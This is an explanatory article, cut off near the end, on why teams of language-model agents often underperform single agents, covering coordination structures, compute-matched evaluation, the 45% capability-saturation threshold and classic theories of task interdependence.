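# Task interdependence and failure modes of multi-agent language-model systems

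## How teams of language-model agents are built

A multi-agent system is a team of two or more language-model agents that work on one task and exchange or combine their outputs. In *The More the Better*, Liu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 300 synthetic credit memos against six written requirements. A team of three agents, each checking two requirements, found two fewer defects and raised 15 more false alarms than a single agent checking all six. The team also used 2.17 times as many tokens, the fragments of text in which developers measure and bill a model's work.

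Results like this one raise the question that most research on such teams addresses, which is why several agents working on one task often achieve less than their number suggests, and sometimes less than one agent alone. The agents may fail to agree on a plan and follow it. The parts of the task may also depend on each other too closely to be divided well. The cause affects what a very large number of copies of one model could achieve together.

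### Agents, tools and context windows

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with its own instructions, its own context and a set of tools. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of the loop as

α<sub>t</sub> = π(h<sub>t</sub>),  o<sub>t</sub> = E(α<sub>t</sub>),  h<sub>t+1</sub> = h<sub>t</sub> ⊕ (α<sub>t</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>)

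Here h<sub>t</sub> is the agent's history at step t, which begins with the task description. The model supplies the decision rule π, which turns the history into an action α<sub>t</sub>. The environment E returns a result o<sub>t</sub>, and ⊕ means that the agent appends the action and its result to the history before the next turn.

This history has to fit into the context window, which is all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and notes that accuracy and recall fall as it fills. Windows have become large, and Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million tokens for that model, which came out in September 2026. Long tasks can still outgrow the window, and then the software has to cut or summarize the history.

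Each agent in a team has a separate context window, so it sees only part of the team's state. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compare the agents to networked computers, each with its own memory and no automatic access to the others' memory. An agent can learn what another has read or decided only through a message or a shared file. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a main agent can start a subagent for part of the work, but can pass it information only through the written request. The subagent doesn't see the main agent's conversation or the results of its tool calls, and the main agent receives only the subagent's final message.

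Most of the false alarms in Liu's experiment came from this kind of gap. One agent had to check that every statement of the applicant's income matched the figure in the employment section. It flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance to the income, although another agent's requirement covered that sum. The single agent, which had both requirements, did not make this mistake. When Liu showed each team member the four requirements it was not responsible for, the false-alarm rate on defect-free items fell from 1.3% to 0.3%.

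Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, varied how widely information was spread across calls to a simulated clinic. Each caller had a separate agent, and the agents succeeded if they booked an urgent patient on time and found a new slot for the patient who had to make way. With GPT-5.6-sol, the agents succeeded for 92.8% of urgent patients when each patient's facts arrived in one call, compared with 96.8% for a single agent that handled every caller. When the facts arrived over two to five calls, the team's success rate fell to 56.9%, while the single agent's fell only to 92.6%. The clinic is an imperfect model of a team with one shared task because each agent acted for a different person. Missing information also did not explain every failure. With Claude Opus 5, at least one agent had all the scattered facts by the end in 80% of the cases the team missed.

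Agents in a team send each other summaries because sharing the full record would require every agent to read all of it and would fill every context window. Summaries leave out some information, and Kim and colleagues call this loss a "coordination tax".

### Four ways to connect a team

Kim and colleagues sort teams into four structures by which agents communicate with each other. Two of the structures have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In the table, n is the number of agents, k the number of steps each agent takes, r the number of rounds the orchestrator runs, and d the number of rounds in which agents communicate among themselves. The overhead figures come from tests on models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 generations.

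| Structure | Who talks to whom | Model calls grow with | Overhead relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | k | 0% |
| Independent | Each agent reports to a collector at the end | nk | 58% |
| Centralized | The orchestrator and each agent | rnk | 285% |
| Decentralized | Every agent and every other agent | dnk | 263% |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each agent, with some direct links between agents | rnk, plus the direct exchanges | 515% |

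To see how the structures differ, suppose a web shop wants its discount codes to expire. The database must store an expiry date, the checkout must refuse a code after that date, and the customer's account page must display the date. All three changes depend on two minor decisions about what to call the new field and which time zone the date is in.

A single agent reads the code, names the field "expires_at", and stores the date in universal time. Both decisions are still in its context when it writes the checkout rule and the account page. It then runs the tests and fixes what fails. The agent works one step at a time, but it doesn't have to communicate its decisions to other agents.

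In an independent team, three agents take one part each and work at once, and a collector joins their outputs without comparing them. The database agent calls the field "expires_at". The checkout agent cannot see this and looks for "expiry_date". Each piece looks fine alone, and the checkout breaks when the pieces meet. (Some independent teams give every agent the whole job and then vote on the answer. That avoids the mismatch, but it no longer divides the work.)

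A centralized team would probably avoid this error, because the orchestrator reads the code first and writes both decisions into the three assignments. It has more trouble sharing what agents discover after they start work. Suppose the checkout agent finds that the payment service runs on local time. The account page agent needs to know this, but can learn it only through the orchestrator, which has to recognize that another agent needs the information. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes this bottleneck and warns that details are often lost after several such relays.

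In a decentralized team, which has no orchestrator, the checkout agent writes directly to its colleague about the time zone, but the agents must also agree on who does what. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might need to talk, which is 3 pairs for three agents and 45 for ten, whereas an orchestrator needs only one link to each agent. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave coding tasks to teams of up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Agents that chose their own subtasks overwrote each other's files and started on functions before the code they depended on existed. Their median run had 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams that started with a fixed division of the work. Free choice did help with slow teammates, because a fast agent could pick up unfinished work. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average one was 1.42 seconds, compared with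 2.64 under fixed assignments.

A hybrid team combines the two arrangements. The orchestrator settles the field name and time zone when it hands out the parts of the discount job, and the agents can still message each other if other questions come up. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of this type in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The feature has a lead session, teammates that message each other directly, and a shared task list on which no one can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. A file lock keeps two teammates from claiming the same task. They can still overwrite each other's edits to the same source file, so Anthropic advises giving each teammate a different set of files.

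### Success, time and cost

When people call a team more capable than one agent, they may mean that it solves a larger share of its tasks, finishes sooner, or costs less. A team can do better on one of these measures and worse on another.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Suppose, in an invented example, that one agent reads 400,000 tokens and writes 50,000 on a programming task, which costs $5.20. It takes 40 minutes and succeeds on 60% of such tasks. A team of three agents uses three times the tokens, for $15.60, but takes 25 minutes and succeeds on 66%. Including failed attempts, each solved task costs about $23.64 with the team and $8.67 with the single agent. A firm may accept the higher cost to fix an outage but not to handle ten thousand routine tickets.

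The threefold token use in this example is modest. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and often take longer overall because they do so much more computation. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams with a fixed division of work on coding tasks whose subtasks mostly had to wait for one another. These teams finished only 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens.

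Teams of agents can perform much better than a single agent, but they can also use many tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that a research team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Because a chat involves much less work than a research run by one agent, this figure doesn't show how many more tokens the team used than the single agent, or how well the single agent would have done with the same token budget.

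Measuring success may require more than one number. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 5.5, the team in Liu's study caught 87.7% of defects, compared with 82.5% for the single agent, but false alarms rose from 1.3% to 2.5% of defect-free items. If 2% of items contain a defect, a missed defect must be about 11 times as harmful as a false alarm for the team to be the better choice, even before counting its extra tokens. The team also found more defects on both Qwen models in the study. Sonnet 5.5 was the exception because its single agent missed almost nothing.

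### Why people expect teams to help

The most obvious reason to use several agents is that they can work in parallel. If one agent researches a market in Asia while another researches one in Europe, neither has to wait for the other, and together they can cover more material than fits in one context window. Anthropic reports that the main benefit in practice is "thoroughness, not speed". The more a job's subtasks depend on each other's results, the less of it can be done in parallel.

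Separate contexts cause the blind spots described above, but they are also a reason to build teams. A customer-support agent that looks up an order may pull more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history into its context window, where they stay while the agent tries to diagnose a technical fault. Anthropic recommends having a subagent read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that are relevant. This works when someone can say in advance what is relevant. The advantage may also be shrinking, because newer software compresses an agent's history during long runs.

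The case for specialization is more mixed. An agent with 20 or more tools often picks the wrong one, and a few agents with short tool lists can avoid this problem. Dividing agents by job title has worked less well. In one experiment that Anthropic describes, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work, because each needed to know the reasons for the others' decisions. Anthropic advises dividing work by the knowledge it requires, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests.

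People also expect agents to catch each other's mistakes. A second agent can run the tests on a finished program without knowing how the first one wrote it, so this kind of check needs little shared context. However, its quality depends on its criteria. According to Anthropic, a checker told only to judge whether the output is good will approve nearly anything.

### The early belief in more agents

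In 2023 and 2024 these expectations seemed strongly supported. Frameworks such as MetaGPT and AutoGen, which Mieczkowski and colleagues place in this line of work, organized agents into familiar roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), as Liu recounts, treated each sample from one model as an agent, let up to 40 of them vote, and reported rising accuracy on reasoning and programming tests. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), many later projects adopted the assumption that a bigger team does better on any task.

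Simple arithmetic explains much of the effect of majority voting. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. If three samples err independently, their majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%, and more samples raise this further. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers accuracy to 35.2%. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that voting helps on questions where the correct answer is the model's most likely one and hurts on the others.

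These results are now of historical interest. The agents in those studies mostly answered the same short question in parallel, so a vote could correct an occasional error. Kim and colleagues point out that on tasks with many steps in a changing environment, agents develop different understandings of the situation, and an early mistake affects every later step that depends on it.

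## When adding agents helps and when it hurts

Asking one model the same question several times would produce part of the gain that a team of agents achieves. In the voting experiments of 2023 and 2024, accuracy rose even though the model generated each answer without seeing the others. Measuring what collaboration adds therefore requires subtracting the effect of the extra attempts, which many published comparisons do not do.

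### Why one answer is too weak a baseline

A team of K agents that exchange messages for T rounds makes roughly K × T model calls. Researchers often compare such a team with a greedy pass, in which a single model answers once, picking the most probable token at each step. If five agents do better after three rounds, the gain may come from correcting each other's mistakes or simply from making about fifteen calls instead of one.

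Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates these effects using results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025. The results cover 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. A single run had an average accuracy of 0.670. Five agents that answered and then debated reached 0.715, so the debate seems to have added 4.5 percentage points. But a simple majority vote over five answers reached 0.747. The apparent gain therefore has two parts:

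debate − single run = (vote − single run) + (debate − vote)

0.045 = 0.076 − 0.031

The extra samples added 7.6 points, and the debate then removed 3.1 of them (differences were calculated before rounding). The vote used the answers the five agents gave before debating, so the debate required all the same model calls plus several more. Stopping after the first round and counting the answers would have worked better for this team.

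The debate's tokens would in fact have paid for many more than five samples. If each agent reads its peers' latest messages in every round after the first, one debate costs as much as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate samples, where r is the share of a call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The term KT counts the calls, and the other term counts the messages that agents read from each other. Five agents and two rounds give 10 + 20r. If the model writes as much as it reads in a single sample, r is one half and the debate costs as much as 20 samples.

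### The PACE audit

PACE, short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, is a method for making compute-matched comparisons, in which the team and the baseline may spend the same amount of a stated resource. The resource has to be stated because "compute" can mean several things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi records six of them in a resource vector:

R = ⟨R<sub>reason</sub>, R<sub>token</sub>, R<sub>cost</sub>, R<sub>lat</sub>, R<sub>sample</sub>, R<sub>sys</sub>⟩

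A comparison can match six resources: the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers, all tokens it reads and writes, the price in dollars, the running time, the number of independent samples, and the number of calls to outside tools or checkers. A researcher chooses which to match before looking at any results. Tool calls are easy to overlook, and one of the largest gains in the audit, 96.5% against 57.0%, came from a comparison between two sides with unequal tools.

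Baselines fall into four categories according to what the single model receives.

| Category | What the single model receives | What a win for the team shows |
|---|---|---|
| A: greedy | One attempt | The team beats one attempt, for whatever reason |
| B: sampled | Several independent attempts and a vote | The team beats repeated sampling, though it may have spent more |
| C: resource-matched | The same budget of a declared resource | The team beats this baseline under that budget |
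| D: frontier | A range of budgets, which give a curve of accuracy against cost | The team beats the curve at its own cost |

A researcher can credit a team with a gain only if a baseline used at least as much of every declared resource and still did worse. A baseline that used no more of any resource and did at least as well rules out a gain. Any other result leaves the question open. Choi and colleagues' data rule out a gain because the vote used fewer tokens than the debate and did better. If the debate had reached 0.76, it would have beaten the vote of five, but it would still have needed to beat a vote of about 20 to show a gain after accounting for tokens.

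The audit applied this method to 516 team configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies report both a greedy and a sampled baseline, which gives 318 cases where the same team can be compared with both. The team beat the greedy pass in 123 of these cases, but 53 of those gains disappeared against the sampled baseline. Only 15 of the 53 had exceeded statistical noise against the greedy pass. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate, and they failed to beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Under the crediting rule, 51 of the 516 configurations counted as gains, 356 did not, and 109 were undecided.

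These averages describe nine chosen studies, not agent teams in general. Six of the nine are sceptical audits, and one study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Without that study, the average difference shrinks to −0.029. The two studies that matched budgets show a smaller average loss of 0.012, and the larger of them, an equal-token test of multi-hop reasoning, finds almost no difference. Results also depend on who runs the baseline. A method by Ke and colleagues beat the baselines by 8.9 points in their own paper but trailed them by 2.4 points when other researchers audited it.

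About half of the configurations come from studies of debate, where all agents usually receive the same question and the same facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between such agents cannot add any information about the answer beyond what is in the shared prompt. Discussion may still improve the agents' reasoning, but the same computation could instead go to more samples or longer reasoning. Communication is more likely to help when agents have different evidence, when an outside checker rejects bad changes, or when the agents run on models that make different mistakes.

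The audit includes an experiment on shared and divided evidence with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model far behind current ones. On 250 exam questions, five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in scores is within the margin of error, but the debate used 40% more tokens.

In the other half of the experiment, each of five agents saw the same four clues, which favored a wrong answer, and two of six private clues, which favored the right one. Agents that debated were right on 18.2% of items, compared with 1.0% for a vote with about the same token budget. Both scores were below the 25% expected from random guessing, while one agent that saw all the clues scored 92.5% with only 777 tokens. If the evidence fits in one context window, this model does far better as a single agent.

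Adding samples or agents also stops helping once they mostly repeat each other. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many of a team's N agents contribute independent evidence. In its formula, the number of useful agents has a hard ceiling when the exponent β is close to zero, but each additional agent still contributes something when β is positive.

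### Six kinds of task

We can learn little from exam questions about agents that search the web or edit files over many turns. Kim and colleagues ran the broadest experiment on this kind of work, posted in December 2025 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They tested a single agent and their four team structures on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, for 260 configurations. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout. To match computation, they set out to give the single agent and each team the same maximum number of iterations in total, which meant fewer for each team member than for the single agent.

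The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change for the best and worst team structures. On financial analysis, for example, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

| Task | Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Finance Agent | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
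| Web research | BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | WorkBench | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | PlanCraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

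Averaged over all benchmarks and structures, teams lowered performance by 0.3%. This figure is little help in choosing a design, because it combines a near doubling of performance on one task with a loss of more than two thirds of successes on another.

Records of individual runs suggest where the contrast comes from. In one PlanCraft task, the goal was to craft a diorite wall, a Minecraft building block. The single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move six pieces of diorite into the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralized team split the same job among three agents, assigning one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent did necessary work. The team used tokens on reports about the other two assignments.

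Adding agents helped on a finance task about a merger. The single agent searched the news, skimmed company filings, and then spent five turns following up leads one at a time, but its research was still too narrow. The centralized team had one agent research news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Each of these agents could finish without knowing what the others had found, whereas each step in Minecraft changes the materials available for the next.

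Kim and colleagues conclude that the order in which steps must happen matters more than difficulty, citing the two benchmarks' similar complexity scores, 0.407 for finance and 0.419 for planning. The runs themselves are more persuasive than the scores, which are weak evidence because Kim and colleagues took the teams' observed losses into account when assigning them.

In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, inefficient structures did worse on benchmarks with many tools, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the similarity of results within each benchmark. WorkBench, which had the most tools of the six benchmarks (16), was also one of those where a decentralized team came out slightly ahead.

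Most of these teams had three working agents. In a smaller test with up to nine, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at seven agents and then declined, while centralized teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. The total number of turns grew faster than the number of agents n, approximately as

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

By this formula, a team of ten would take about 157 turns, compared with an average of 7.2 for a single agent. If the total budget is fixed, each agent has less left for its own part of the task. The formula comes from averages over a few structures, so the ten-agent figure is only a rough guide.

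### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude from their data, as their main rule, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They call this capability saturation. One reason to expect something like this is that a team has to coordinate on every task, including those one agent would have solved alone. If a single agent already succeeds on 80% of tasks, a team can gain at most 20 percentage points from that coordination.

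The figure of 45% comes from a regression, an equation that predicts each configuration's success rate from 19 terms such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Two of the terms determine the threshold. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. Below this point the equation predicts that more agents help, and above it that they hurt.

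On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each combination had only 20 tasks, so a success rate could easily be off by 20 points in either direction. In six of the 16, the best team and the single agent differed by only one task.

The check also compared one agent with whichever of four team structures scored highest. This favors the teams, and a developer who has to choose a structure in advance can't pick the winner that way. If we use the centralized structure every time, the published scores show that the team did worse than the single agent in all seven combinations where the single agent solved 45% or more. In the nine combinations below 45%, the team did better in five, tied in two and did worse in two. This stricter comparison supports the warning against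 teams for strong agents much better than it supports the promise of gains for weak ones.

The threshold's location is also uncertain. The 0.040 in the formula has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The evidence for the 0.236 is weaker than it first appears, because the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks and results on the same benchmark resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the term's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They note that the single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor by itself, but that term is positive and shows only that teams tend to do well on the tasks where single agents do well.

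Chance can produce a similar pattern. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the team's gain is its score minus the single agent's score. A single agent that has bad luck gets a low score, and the team then seems to gain, while a lucky agent makes the team look worse. They prove that a line fitted to gains against single-agent scores will tend to have the slope

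λβ − (1 − λ)

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. If teams are equally useful at every level, β is zero. With λ at 0.8, the fitted slope is still −0.2, so teams appear to become less useful as agents improve.

If teams also make no difference on average, this effect puts the crossing point at the average single-agent score. That average was 46.6% in Kim and colleagues' study, very close to their 45% threshold. Some of the decline is probably real, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but the exact threshold deserves little weight. The published version calls it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

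### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues also asked whether teams multiply mistakes. They use the term error amplification for two quantities of very different size. The task-level measure divides the share of tasks a team fails by the share a single agent fails:

A<sub>task</sub> = (1 − P<sub>team</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>single</sub>)

The ratio of the teams' failure rate to that of single agents is about 1.1 to 1.3. For instance, independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of all tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates is 0.630/0.534, or 1.18.

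The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the record of a run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Its value is 1.0 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams and 17.2 for independent teams. In a January 2026 post on Google's research site, Kim and colleagues described it as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams gave about seventeen times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks, and even a team that failed every time would have only 1.87 times as many failures.

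Independent teams ranked last on both measures, and Kim and colleagues give a plausible explanation. An orchestrator reads the agents' work before combining it and can catch a contradiction, while an independent team passes every mistake on. In 8.3% of cases, centralized teams left out a fact they had already established, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. More elaborate coordination also introduced failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred in 1.8% of cases with centralized teams and 12.4% with hybrid ones.

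The evidence that amplified errors explain the teams' results is weak. In the regression, the trace-level measure did not predict success by itself (p = 0.658). It was associated with lower success where single agents were strong, and this association remained statistically significant after correcting for similar results within a benchmark (p = 0.030).

### How far the study can be trusted

The comparison was probably less even than intended. A single agent could take up to 10 iterations, while a centralized team could take up to 45 (three agents with three iterations each per round, for up to five rounds). On average, single agents took 7.2 turns and centralized teams took 27.7. Kim and colleagues also report equal budgets of about 4,800 reasoning tokens, but centralized teams must have used more tokens than single agents, because they had almost the same success rate with less than a third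 as many successes per token.

The teams used more computation than the single agent, which makes their losses on planning more convincing and their gains on finance less so. In the merger example, the single agent covered too little material, but with more turns it might have read the same filings as the team. By PACE's rule, the finance gain remains unconfirmed until someone tests a single agent that can use as much computation as the team.

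The independent teams were also a weak version of this design, because their collector took no vote. Their poor results therefore do not apply to agents that each attempt the whole task and then vote. The study did not include such a baseline, so we cannot tell how much of a team's gain repeated attempts would have achieved.

The regression predicts success rates less well than the study's emphasis on it suggests. It explains 37.3% of their variation on configurations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). An equation with only four parameters, based on model ability, tools and the number of agents, explains 36.0%, so the measurements of overhead, messages and redundancy together add little. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues reported an R² of 0.513 for an earlier version with four benchmarks. The fit became worse when they added two more.

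The equation is better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It picked the best structure for 87% of left-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks, so developers cannot count on the same accuracy for a new kind of task.

### Tests on later models

The newest models in the main regression were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on three later models, using only the web research benchmark. Moving from a single agent to the best team raised the score from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash. The gain was smallest for GPT-5.2, which had the highest single-agent score. The equation predicted that the hybrid structure would be best for all three models, but a centralized or decentralized team did better each time.

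Yang and Shi ran the most direct test of the threshold, using customer service tasks. In their benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an agent that advised on policy. Yang and Shi preregistered their plan and simulated about 7,950 conversations with six small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Qwen3.5.

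Each team could write about four times as many tokens as a single agent used in a typical long conversation, but the team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and setting that passed the technical checks and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower. Because the single agents usually used fewer tokens and scored higher, the results rule out a gain for this team design under PACE's rule.

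The threshold correctly predicted all ten losses where the single agent was clearly above 45%, but so would a rule that teams always lose. The two rules make different predictions only when the single agent is below 45%. In the two cases where it clearly was, both in phone support, the threshold predicted a gain, but success fell from 32.7% to 19.3% with GPT-5-nano and from 34.0% to 12.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the Gemini team matched the single agent at 5.5 times its typical token use, and the GPT-5-nano team still lost by 10 points.

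About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. Dividing the labor also did not clearly reduce forbidden changes to the database, which a separate policy advisor should prevent. These fell from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations, which is within the margin of error, while failures to make a necessary change rose from 126 to 268.

The experiment is limited as evidence about teams in general because the orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and might have lost by less if it had. It named a tool that did not exist in 13% of its orders for a change, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of the orders exactly as written. In a small trial, giving the orchestrator the descriptions raised this share to 13 of 18, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with them.

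In the main experiment, where GPT-5.2 played the simulated customer, the GPT-5-nano team tied with the single agent on the airline task. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the team scored 10 points higher than the single agent, which scored 37.3%. This was the only clear gain in the study and one of many comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

Yang and Shi could not determine whether teams do worse relative to single agents as models improve. They estimate that the gain from using a team falls by 0.41 points for each additional point of single-agent ability, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.51 to a rise of 0.68. The tasks differed too much for 12 combinations to reveal a trend.

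None of the models in these tests is among the strongest of late 2026. Liu's credit-memo experiment used models closer to that level, and its results fit the general idea of saturation better than the specific 45% threshold. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the team of agents found more defects than the single agent, even though the single agent was already far above the threshold. The team had no such advantage with the stronger Sonnet 5.5.

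## Task interdependence and how to measure it

The contrast between finance and planning in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that developers should consider task interdependence when deciding which tasks to divide. Task interdependence is the degree to which one part of a task depends on the results or decisions of other parts. Organization theorists and software engineers studied interdependence for decades before language models existed, and most of their ideas also apply to agents.

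### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence

The sociologist James Thompson introduced the standard classification of interdependence in 1967. Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) point out in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* that Thompson was describing how work flows between whole units, such as branches and plants. Later researchers often applied the same categories to members of one team.

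With pooled interdependence, units work separately and someone combines their outputs at the end. Three agents that translate a web shop's menus into German, French and Spanish work this way. They need a few common rules, such as a maximum length for button labels, but they don't need to talk to each other.

In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input. For example, one agent designs a database table, another writes the code that reads it, and a third writes the manual from the finished code. The agents need a schedule, and a mistake in the table affects both the code and the manual.

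With reciprocal interdependence, each unit's output is the other's input. Suppose one agent writes a phone app and another writes the server that supplies its data. The app needs delivery dates, so the server agent adds them, but this makes the server's replies too slow. The app agent then has to request dates only for recent orders, and the server agent has to change the server again to match. Neither agent can finish first, so they have to adjust to each other as they work.

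Thompson ranked these from simplest to most complex and argued that organizations should keep the most complex interdependence inside a single unit. For agents, this would mean giving the app and the server to the same agent if both fit in its context.

The classification doesn't specify exactly when two tasks count as interdependent. Raveendran and colleagues recommend a definition from 2012, by which two tasks are interdependent if the value of doing each one depends on whether someone also does the other. The dependence can be one-way, and it exists no matter who does the tasks. But this definition is too broad for deciding how to divide work among agents. A payment form is worthless without the code that charges the card, yet two agents could write the two parts without exchanging a message if both knew the interface, the exact form in which the parts pass data. A team slows down when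 agents need each other's results or decisions during the work.

### Why some tasks divide cleanly

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes nearly decomposable systems, which are made up of groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out within hours, while differences between rooms last for days.

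Simon represents the links as a matrix whose entry r<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If we sort the cubicles by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every other entry is at most a small number ε. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends on them only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes.

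The ideal task for a team resembles this building. Each agent works alone on one room for a while, then reports a short summary, which is all the other agents need. In the building, a weak connection between rooms has a small effect because little heat passes through a thick wall. Software is different because even a single mismatched field name can break the whole checkout, as with the discount codes.

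In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) shows how programmers can weaken the links between a system's parts. Parnas treats a module as a "responsibility assignment", a part of the work that one person or group takes on. The example is a small program that reads lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by moving words from the front to the end, and prints them all in alphabetical order. From "red brick house" it also produces "brick house red" and "house red brick".

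Most programmers would divide this program by its steps, with separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. These modules all work directly on the stored text, so a change in the storage format affects every one. In Parnas's design, only one module handles storage. The others call a function to get, say, the third character of the second word in line 7, and the people writing them don't need to know the format. Parnas calls this information hiding. It also lets people start working separately sooner, because they have to agree on only a few function names and inputs, whereas dividing by steps requires them to design shared tables together.

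### Work, critical path and the limit on speedup

A dependency graph shows the order in which the parts of a task can happen. Each node is a subtask with a duration, and an arrow from A to B means that B has to wait for A's output. Suppose a web shop wants to let customers return goods online.

| Subtask | Minutes | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Define what a return record contains | 10 | – |
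| B. Create the database table | 15 | A |
| C. Build the customer's return form | 25 | A |
| D. Program the refund | 30 | B |
| E. Build the warehouse screen | 20 | B |
| F. Write the confirmation emails | 10 | A |
| G. Join the parts and test them | 20 | C, D, E, F |
| H. Release the feature | 10 | G |

Four paths lead through this graph:

- A → B → D → G → H, 85 minutes
- A → B → E → G → H, 75 minutes
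- A → C → G → H, 65 minutes
- A → F → G → H, 50 minutes

The total work W is the sum of all the durations, 140 minutes. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must wait for each other, and its length S is 85 minutes. Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, derives a limit on speedup from these two numbers. One agent does every subtask in turn, so it needs time T(1) = W. A team of n agents needs at least S, because no number of agents can shorten a chain in which each step waits for the one before. Therefore

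speedup = T(1) / T(n) ≤ W / S

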